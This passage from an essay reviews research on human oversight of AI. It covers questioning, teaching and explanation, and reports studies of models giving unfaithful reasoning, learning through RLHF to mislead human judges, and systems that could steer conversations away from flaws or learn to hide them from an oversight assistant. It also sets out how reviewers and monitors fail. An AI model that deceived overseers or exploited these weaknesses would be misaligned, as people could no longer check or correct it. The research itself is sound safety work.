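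People who saw questions recognised flawed statements more accurately than people who read explanations or had no help. The advantage over explanations is surprising because the AI system was always correct, so participants could have done very well by believing whatever it told them. One likely reason is that a question makes readers do some of the reasoning, whereas they can read an explanation without thinking about it.

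Because the system never made a mistake, the experiment could not show whether questions protect people from a system that does. A misleading question might prompt just as much thought in the wrong direction. The participants also faced only a small knowledge gap, since most adults can see that one case does not prove a general rule once somebody draws their attention to it. The result suggests that questions can remedy inattention, a common problem in oversight, but it provides little evidence about whether they help an overseer who could not answer them however hard she thought.

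### Opponents who want a good proof

A questioner can also help the person she is challenging. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes a mathematical proof as a conversation between a Prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and a Skeptic, who has accepted the premises. The Skeptic can challenge each step by asking why it follows or by offering a counterexample, a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. Neither party gains from a bad proof. The Skeptic wants to be convinced if the argument is good, and her objections help the Prover improve it. Debate, by contrast, is zero-sum and needs a separate judge.

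An overseer playing the Skeptic needs some command of the subject to find a counterexample, but to ask why a step follows, she only has to notice that she doesn't see why and be willing to say so. If the gap between her and the system is in reasoning, she can keep asking until the system has broken the step into smaller ones she can follow. But if the system tends to back down when challenged, it may withdraw a sound step when she only wanted an explanation.

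*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) makes a language model the Skeptic and a human expert the Prover. The expert makes statements about a subject, and the program records what she asserts and denies. The model flags possible conflicts among these as "tensions". The expert can withdraw a statement, refine it, or reject the claim that there is a conflict. If she accepts the claim, the program records the inference behind it, and over time these inferences form a knowledge base that other software can use. The expert can end up with any position that is coherent.

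Allen tried this with one expert on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. The model extracted ten statements from the passage and raised seven challenges. Six of the challenges matched problems that the standard's designers had debated, according to a later study of their 8,820 emails, 666 logged issues and 152 conference calls.

The expert withdrew one statement, that the relation "was derived from" is enough to tell whether two records in different contexts concern the same thing. Under the standard, a report may be derived from a table and the table from a survey without the report counting as derived from the survey. But if one thing is the same as a second and the second is the same as a third, the first must be the same as the third, so derivation can't substitute for identity.

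The trial shows that the procedure can run from beginning to end, but not that the questions taught the expert anything, because she had helped edit the standard. Allen says testing for new discoveries would take a different experiment. The model's training data may also have included the designers' debates, since the standard and much of the discussion around it are public.

Allen argues that the model's errors do little damage because the expert makes the final decision. If the model proposes a conflict that isn't real, she rejects it and loses one turn. If it misses a real conflict, both may overlook it, a problem Allen leaves to future work. The first point assumes that she knows the subject better than the model does. An overseer who knows less might accept a false conflict and withdraw a true statement, the same failure that Jittham looked for in models. Elenchus is therefore better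 suited to questions on which the overseer is the authority, such as what she wants a contract to achieve or how much risk she will accept. The small questions that Zhou and colleagues' system asks before it builds a website serve the same purpose.

When the system knows more than the overseer, its questions can only build on what she already understands. The child could answer his grandmother because he had been swimming. The boy in the *Meno* could count and knew what a square was, and Socrates told him the one new word he needed, "diagonal". The side of the doubled square is the square root of eight, which no fraction expresses exactly. The boy could not have stated it with the numbers he knew, so Socrates invited him to point to the line instead. A system may sometimes find a similar way around a concept the overseer lacks. But if it relies on patterns in proteins that have no short description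 and no picture a person could check, its questions may lead her to a conclusion she can follow without showing her why the system reached its own.

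## Explanation and teaching by the system

When a system relies on concepts that its overseer lacks, it could try to teach them to her. This cooperative approach puts most of the burden on the system, which has to work out what she doesn't know, choose what to tell her and explain it in terms she can use. The approach also depends on good faith, as nearly every conversation does. The philosopher Paul Grice set out what that involves.

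### What cooperation presupposes

*Logic and Conversation* (1975) sets out Grice's cooperative principle, under which speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of a conversation requires at that point. Grice divided the principle into four maxims. Under quantity, speakers give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under quality, they say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under relation, they stay relevant, and under manner, they are clear, brief and orderly.

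Listeners use these maxims to infer more than a speaker says. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. If the passer-by knows that it is closed, he has misled the driver without saying anything false. Similarly, when a system reports that a program passed its tests, an overseer infers that the tests covered the parts that matter and that the system has found no other fault.

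Such inferences are safe only if the listener can assume cooperation, which requires a shared goal, as VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) make explicit in *Flout at Your Own Risk*. When goals differ, the overseer is again dealing with a biased sender like the one in Crawford and Sobel's model. She may be in this position with a system that has learned, from training on human approval, to seek acceptance even for wrong answers.

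### Partners who cooperate and still fail

Communication can fail even when everyone shares a goal. VanderHoeven and colleagues tested language models on a building task with a shared goal. Three "directors" each saw one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks, and a "builder" had to assemble it from their instructions without seeing it. The structures were three layers high on a three-by-three base, and each game lasted 20 turns. Some games began with part of the structure in place, so the researchers measured the increase in the percentage of correctly placed blocks.

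With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, a single builder that could see all three sides gained 62 percentage points. When directors had to give the builder instructions, the gain fell to 10 points, even though every model could still see everything. When each director saw only its own side, the gain was 6 points, or 1 point if the builder could not try out moves before choosing one. Most of the loss seems to have come from putting information into words and acting on those words, rather than from dividing the information among the directors. The comparison may exaggerate this, because the lone builder also received three suitable moves to choose from each turn.

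Of the maxim violations, false and irrelevant instructions did the most damage, since they often left the builder with no valid move. Longer messages from a weaker director also led to more failures, while giving two instructions at once made hardly any difference. A more capable builder carried out more moves, but their correctness did not improve. VanderHoeven and colleagues explain that a capable listener can find some workable reading of an inaccurate instruction, though not one that fits what the director saw. An overseer who is good at making sense of things may likewise find a workable but wrong reading of a muddled explanation.

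They also define a score for how much of the needed content an instruction conveys. A director's instruction that is true and unambiguous but mentions only one of two missing blocks scores one half. Only someone who can see the director's view can calculate this score. An overseer, like the builder, can't see that view, so she can judge whether a message makes sense but not how much it leaves out.

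These were small models talking to each other, and VanderHoeven and colleagues make no claim about how models converse with people. People may ask better questions than the builder did, but they also differ more in what they already know, which makes it harder to decide what to tell them.

### A system that models its user

Most research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems produce their outputs, inspects a system's internal parts. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps a person understand it over a conversation of many turns, using a mental model of that person.

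The system first estimates what the user knows and where she is confused. It may keep track of the conversation, noting for example that she has never heard of gravitational waves, or it may maintain an explicit map of her knowledge. It then decides what to explain, sometimes offering a clarification she did not ask for or suggesting something to explore. It revises its estimate based on her replies, which show how well the explanation worked. Meanwhile, she builds a mental model of the system, a set of expectations about how it reasons and what it will do. Kim and colleagues value this mental model for its own sake, because it helps people keep up with increasingly complex systems.

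Their imagined chess tutor shows how the first step affects the second. A player might understand sacrifices but struggle with slow manoeuvring. The tutor would set puzzles she can't quite solve alone but could solve with guidance, a range the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. Without an estimate of her knowledge, the tutor could only guess what she needs or explain everything at length. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, a tailored lesson saves the receiver's effort, which is scarcer than the sender's when the sender is a language model.

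Kim and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. A conversation may never touch on some important behaviour, and a deceptive system could steer the conversation away from it. They write that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool for a system that deceives deliberately and successfully, and that direct inspection may suit high-stakes uses better. In 2025, they wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a period in which people could catch up.

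They also warn that a system's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. An accurate picture of what the overseer has misunderstood helps the system teach her well, but it also indicates which errors she would miss, so the system could use it to mislead her.

Kim and colleagues suggest combining conversation with inspection for a system that might deceive. Researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the model while it explained what had changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A false explanation would then have to fit evidence that the system did not choose. This should be a harder test than questioning alone, which a consistent liar can pass, but they describe it as a possibility and report no trial.

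Testing any such method is difficult because the user's replies are part of it. Two people may receive different lessons from the same system, so researchers cannot easily repeat an experiment or isolate what caused the result. The overseer's colleagues also cannot inspect what she has learned. Kim and colleagues suggest that the system write a summary at the end. Her colleagues could read it, but someone would also have to check it.

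### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can acquire a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of the game.

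AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. At any position, the researchers could see the line of play it preferred and other lines it had rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. To find a concept, they looked for weights that made this sum at least as high along the preferred line as along the rejected ones, move by move, while keeping the weights few and small. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. They ignored lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, since its choice between those might be arbitrary.

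They then filtered the results for novelty and teachability. For novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between people and kept only concepts that carried information specific to AlphaZero's games. For teachability, they showed examples of a concept to another AI agent that did not have it, and kept the concept if the agent then improved faster at playing such positions. Examples based on randomly chosen weights should bring no improvement.

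In one of the positions, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by moving the rook to h5. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the idea as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that it is hard to label such ideas without oversimplifying them.

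The grandmasters therefore learned from examples instead of definitions. They tried puzzles built around the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles. They found AlphaZero's move more often after the lessons, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

The evidence is limited. In the 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. If the researchers divided these evenly among the three stages, each score is based on 12 to 16 puzzles, and one more correct answer adds 6 to 8 percentage points. All four players took the lessons, so the study can't show how much they would have gained from practice alone. It counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable when AlphaZero is much the stronger player, but this tests whether the grandmasters could predict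 the program, not whether they could correct it.

The researchers, not AlphaZero, found the concepts by inspecting the system and chose the examples used to teach them. The study is therefore evidence that people can narrow the gap between their concepts and a system's, but hardly any evidence that the system's own explanations would narrow it. Schut and colleagues also chose these pupils because they were among the few people close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from examples without explanations, and most overseers will start much further from the level of the system they oversee.

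### New words for machine concepts

Chess grandmasters can learn an idea from positions without naming it. In other fields, people would probably need words to discuss what they had learned, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that existing words are misleading. In 2017, for example, OpenAI called one unit in a language model a "sentiment neuron" because its activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit measures exactly what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the match is partial and that someone still has to find out where it fails.

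Hewitt and colleagues add new words to a language model's vocabulary, training only the numbers that represent each word. A good new word is precise enough to be informative and general enough to use often, and it combines with ordinary words in a sentence. Two of their words convey human ideas to the model, one about the length of an answer and the other about variety among answers. A third stands for the model's own standard of a good answer, and using it in requests helps people see which kinds of answer the model rates highly.

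Some researchers expect larger models to converge on human concepts, which would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human ability, but will probably widen as machines surpass it. Others think a long description in ordinary language would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it might be, but compare this to describing a house every time instead of using the word "house".

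They also concede that a person can refer to a concept without understanding it. An overseer could use the word for the model's standard in every request and still be unable to tell which of two new answers the model would prefer. To learn that, she would need examples and practice, as the grandmasters did.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A lesson can be clear and convincing but still give a false account of the system. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds as though it does. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but they justified the choice with arguments about the question, without mentioning the pattern.

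Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether this trace affects the answer. Without intervention, the three models tested included an expected element in over 99% of their responses. When the researchers inserted a hint into the trace that steered the model away from that element, the Qwen models included the element in less than 15% of responses. DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% of responses after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one.

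The trace therefore affects the answer, but according to the paper's title the models do not disclose its influence. If an overseer asks a model afterwards why it gave an answer, its explanation may omit the hint, even if she could have found the hint by reading the trace. She may not have access to the trace either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

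Training can also make wrong answers more plausible. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained with a reward based on human approval. They did not set out to make the models deceptive. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer about a long passage, or a program for a coding problem, was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and some wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

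Those models were small and are now old, and the judges were rushed, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. But the same mechanism appeared in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments with an AI judge, where a model kept gaining approval while its accuracy fell. Legibility training counters this by rewarding legible solutions only when they are correct, which requires an answer key.

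### Displayed reasoning and deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that displayed reasoning makes deference possible without necessarily causing it. Step-by-step language makes a system look like something that thinks, so handing it a judgement seems to make sense. But before people defer to a source, they also need to believe that it is more accurate or better informed than they are, and the reputation of computers for precision and objectivity encourages that belief. In a study that Lack and colleagues cite, some clinicians responded to an explanation that contradicted known medical facts by saying that "the model must know something I don't".

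Their argument is conceptual, whereas Palod and colleagues measured the effect of several kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each person judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam. Half the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Most participants could follow the subject but not solve the problems. After R1 gave an answer, a different model wrote the arguments for and against it.

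| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. This only partly supports the paper's conclusion that traces lead people to accept more answers whether they are right or wrong. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because that raised acceptance of both kinds of answer.

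Arguments for and against had the best result on wrong answers, but chance could explain the difference. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% about 30% of the time. It would produce a gap as large as the one on right answers, between 60.4% and 75.0%, about 3% of the time. Both calculations treat a person's judgements as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

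The last column of the table is more worrying, because participants gave the one-sided argument the highest marks for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Another model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not have recorded how R1 reached the answer. Participants' feeling of understanding was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, but the published rates imply that about 45% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 56% when they found the trace unhelpful.

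Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error inserted into some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain step-by-step account. The preferred formats also produced more false alarms, and people trusted them highly but showed little willingness to check them. A developer who chose a format by asking users which they liked could therefore make oversight worse.

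Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking models for reasons. They prefer evidence from trials, as when doctors prescribe a drug that works although nobody fully knows how. That advice goes further than Palod and colleagues' results justify. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of judgements were right with the answer alone and 58.9% with the reasoning trace. An overseer who relied on trials would also know only the system's track record.

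### Predicting and correcting the system

Researchers can test whether an overseer has learned anything by what she can do, rather than by how good the explanation was or whether she feels she understands. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim suggested asking people who have seen a model's explanations to predict its output on new inputs. An overseer also needs to say when that output is wrong and what it should have been.

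A hypothetical example shows why an overseer needs to be able both to predict a system's verdicts and to recognise its errors. Suppose a system gives verdicts on 100 new contracts and is wrong about 10 of them. One overseer has absorbed the system's outlook so fully that she predicts all 100 verdicts and agrees with every one. Another predicts only 92, but she corrects seven of the 10 errors and wrongly reverses two correct verdicts. The first overseer would score higher on a test of prediction alone, but the second raises the final accuracy from 90% to 95%.

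Prediction can still expose an unfaithful explanation if the tester chooses the cases well. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, a reader who believed the models' arguments would expect the same answer after someone reordered the options. A model biased toward option A may change its answer. But the tester will think to reorder the options only if she already suspects that their order influences the model.

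The overseer's score also needs a baseline, since anyone can predict most of the verdicts if nearly all of them are "safe". A comparison group that sees the system's answers without the explanations shows how much the teaching contributed. Small trials will usually miss that contribution. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, researchers need about 150 independent predictions in each group, many more than any of the grandmasters could supply.

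Passing such a test is enough when the new cases resemble the ones she will oversee and include a fair number of the system's errors. Someone must also know the right answers from a source other than the system, such as a computation, an experiment or a later outcome. The system must not have seen the test cases while it was teaching her, and she must take the test without its help. Under those conditions, it matters little if the explanations were not faithful in every detail, because she has shown that she can use what she learned.

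The test is weakest against a system that does not cooperate. Such a system could teach an accurate account of how it ordinarily behaves but leave out a rare exception. If the exception arises in one case in 1,000, a test of 50 random cases has about a 5% chance of including it. To catch it, people would need to inspect the system or design cases to provoke the exception.

For a research plan or a judgement about values, there may be no independent answer against which to check an overseer's corrections. She can then show that she predicts the system's behaviour, but not that she would notice its mistakes. Even where her corrections can be checked, the result applies to the version of the system she studied, and after an update she may be predicting the behaviour of a version no longer in use.

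## What human overseers manage, alone and with AI assistance

An overseer can match a system's score with no effort by always deferring to it. Reading, questioning and researching its answers should therefore raise her score above the system's, or at least let her catch the most important errors. In experiments, people often score lower than the system.

### When checking does worse than trusting

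In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did without help. Gabriel Recchia and his co-authors reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. The pattern also appeared in a repeat of the trial with a stronger model, though not in the task about long stories. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the researchers suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer.

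A person can get a high score by deferring to the assistant whenever she doesn't know the answer, without evaluating its arguments. Suppose a system is right on 70% of questions and she knows the answers to 30%. If she answers those herself and defers on the rest, she scores 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. Once the system can also answer every question she can, she adds nothing to the score.

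The researchers therefore ran a new experiment with questions that few participants could answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question. GPT-3.5's own answers were right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the chat, but would have scored 75% by copying GPT-3.5's answers.

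Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-3.5's answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. It matters for oversight because a method that is only as accurate overall as deferring to the model is still worth using if the errors it catches would have done more harm than the errors it introduces.

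### Sixteen hours of research each

People had much better conditions in the main study. In *Confirmation bias*, 106 UK freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They stated their initial view, read an answer and argument from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they research to check its answer.

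People who did their own research scored 74%, and people who also had the suggestions scored 73%. The 106 participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every suggested answer without reading it.

The participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

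A search that finds no evidence against an answer justifies some added confidence in it, but how much depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never turns up evidence against a right answer. If the research would expose 40% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right to 83%. If it would expose only 4%, the chance rises to just 76%. A layperson who spends 20 minutes researching the law of evidence may be close to the second case but believe her search was as likely to expose a wrong answer as in the first.

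GPT-4's suggestions did little to improve the search. For the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The share was still only 55% among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove it, but seeing the system's answer first may pull both good and bad researchers towards the system's score.

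A common remedy for such bias is to have people commit to a view before they see the AI's. Participants in the main study did this, but it did not prevent the bias, probably because they knew too little to give their first view any weight. Hiding the system's answer may not work either. An overseer asked to judge whether a system is telling the truth about its own aims can guess what it would say, and may be inclined to believe it because of its good record elsewhere.

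*Confirmation bias* recommends comparing any oversight method with simple deference and checking that its advantage holds for harder questions and more capable systems. The authors knew of no published test with human judges in which a method had beaten a leading model that chose which answer to defend. They also say their results are evidence only against the simple methods they tried. A debate over several turns, or expert judges, might do better.

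### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. When the AI did better alone, adding a person usually lowered the score. But an AI system that is better overall may still be worse on some cases, and an organisation could give people only those cases.

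In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked raters to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models was accurate. The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

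The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority view of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

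Different groups of raters then received different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| Shown to the rater | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
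| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly worse than with nothing |
| The same, with confidence as well | 84% | Clearly worse than with nothing |
| Opposing cases for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong, so they brought no significant gain overall. Jain and colleagues call this harm over-reliance. Only quotations without conclusions improved accuracy in the first column without reducing it in the second. They saved raters from searching but left the judgement to them. The opposing cases resembled a one-turn debate, and raters may have ignored them because they contained twice as much text as any other form of help. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides.

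In a larger follow-up, raters with quotations reached a majority accuracy of 84.5% on the doubtful sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. This was better than deferring to the fact-checker and cut the number of errors from about 236 to 167. The quotations may not explain all of the improvement, because some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing its forms of assistance as its reviewers improved.

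Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person would see, so even better human raters couldn't correct them. By the published figures, about 125 of the fact-checker's 236 errors were in the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident. The AI's confidence also determines which sentences people examine, so if the AI were confidently wrong about one type of claim, people would not see any claims of that type.

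Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion about how to divide work between people and AI. They found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction, though showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases well. Both studies used online fact-checking tasks, so we can learn little from either about work in which people cannot look up the evidence.

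### As the gap in ability grows

Dividing the cases works only while people are better than the AI at some of them. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. Language models of different strengths played four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to outwit it. The paper measured the gap in general ability in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

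They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about finding a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell for stronger systems.

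Debate looks much the safest of the four games, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right about half the time by guessing. *Confirmation bias* gives another reason for caution about the debate results. Stronger judges won more often, and stronger debaters did not make them lose more often, but the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. The overseers in these games were also language models, so the figures do not give the odds that a person would fail. They do suggest that an overseer's chances of success depend heavily on the task, and are poor for someone who has to find a hidden flaw unaided.

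### Assistants built for oversight

Some AI safety researchers would use AI systems trained only for oversight to search for flaws in other AI systems. The plan relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. For example, someone might have to try millions of requests to learn whether a coding tool ever inserts malicious code. Once a request triggers it, a competent programmer can read the output and see what is wrong.

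This difference also makes the assistants easier to train. A developer can reward an assistant for each flaw that a separate check confirms, without first paying people to find flaws. The same approach works for explanations of a system's internal parts. If an assistant describes what makes one unit of a neural network active, the developer can use the description to predict the unit's activity on new text and compare the prediction with the unit's actual activity. With enough training of this kind, a small assistant might be better at oversight than a much larger general-purpose system.

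The AI assistant's purpose would still be to inform a person. To measure how well it does this, researchers would let someone work with the assistant and then ask her probing questions about the system under examination. With a better assistant, she should answer more questions correctly and encounter fewer surprises later. This test is more demanding than asking whether she found the assistant helpful, but it only works if the researchers know the answers to their questions.

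One objection to using an AI assistant is that someone must now understand the assistant. Supporters can reply that the overseer needs to check only what it finds, not how it searched, and that a small system with a narrow task is less likely to have developed unexpected aims. This reply is convincing when the assistant reports a flaw, which she can then check, but when it reports none, she cannot tell whether the system under review is sound or the assistant missed a problem.

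An overseer could measure how often her AI assistant finds flaws by planting some. If it finds 45 out of 50, she can reasonably expect it to find most flaws of that type, but not of types that nobody thought to plant. Some flaws are hard to confirm even after the assistant reports them, such as sabotage in a system's research that is subtle enough to fool an expert. And if a developer trains a system to avoid the flaws the assistant reports, the system may learn to hide them instead. Using the assistant only for inspections after training reduces that risk, but the developer then gives up one of its main uses, which is helping to train the system.

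### The cost of staying alert

Even an overseer who could recognise every error may stop looking carefully when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes one error in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer checks 100 a day. An error will reach her about once every ten working days, and there is a 14% chance that none will in 20. If she reports no errors for a month, she and her manager therefore learn little about whether she is paying attention.

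According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to ensure consistent human oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then rationally choose to do without human review and accept occasional failures, limit its use of the AI, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

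Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to put in, her employer cannot observe it, and her pay depends on whether the final output is correct. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a careful check catches 90% of errors and takes three minutes of effort, which the reviewer values at $2. With one error in 20 outputs, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 4.5 percentage points, so a bonus of about $44 for each correct output makes it worthwhile. With one error in 1,000, checking adds only 0.09 points, and the bonus has to be about $2,200. She would receive it for nearly every output, almost always for work the AI had already done correctly.

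More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a long perfect record, can slow this growth in required pay but not stop it. Under a simple bonus, the required pay rises at least tenfold when errors become ten times rarer. For the best possible scheme, Yin and colleagues prove a minimum that rises by a fixed amount each time errors become ten times rarer, if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. Their model excludes fines. A $2,200 fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same incentive at far less cost to her employer, but few people would accept such a job, and somebody would have to find the errors she missed.

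Their own solution is to plant errors. The employer secretly makes the AI give a wrong output on a small share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If two outputs in every 100 contain a planted error, a bonus of about $111 per catch makes careful checking worthwhile for her. That averages $2 per output, which equals the value of her effort. The amount does not depend on how rarely the AI fails by itself. The employer can also use the planted errors to measure how many she catches, since the AI's natural errors are too rare for that.

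The method works only if planted errors look like real ones. If reviewers learn to recognise them, they can collect the bonuses and approve everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and people later corrected. But people had to notice those mistakes to correct them, so reviewers get no practice on the ones that everyone missed.

Bastani and Cachon's work is also a reason to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose 80% of the errors in the example fall within 2% of the outputs, and the reviewer knows which 2%. A reviewer who checked 100 of those a day would encounter four errors a day instead of one a fortnight. Jain and colleagues tested this arrangement, and it has the same weakness, since nobody would read the other 98% of outputs, which would contain one error in every 4,900.

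In these models, careful review depends on pay, with no role for professional pride or concern for the people an error would hurt, and enough effort will expose the error. In the GPT-4 study, the last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Those without the suggested questions scored 74%, the same as the earlier group without a bonus. The groups were small and other instructions changed too, but the result is consistent with the idea that extra pay does not help people who lack the knowledge to answer correctly.

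### Losing the skill to oversee

People might gradually lose that knowledge as they hand work to an AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published in July 2026, argues that people build and keep the skill to oversee a task by doing it, and that the AI now does it instead. In one example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them may lose the ability to sense what is missing from a contract. As the AI improves, her review has to meet a higher standard, but she gets less practice.

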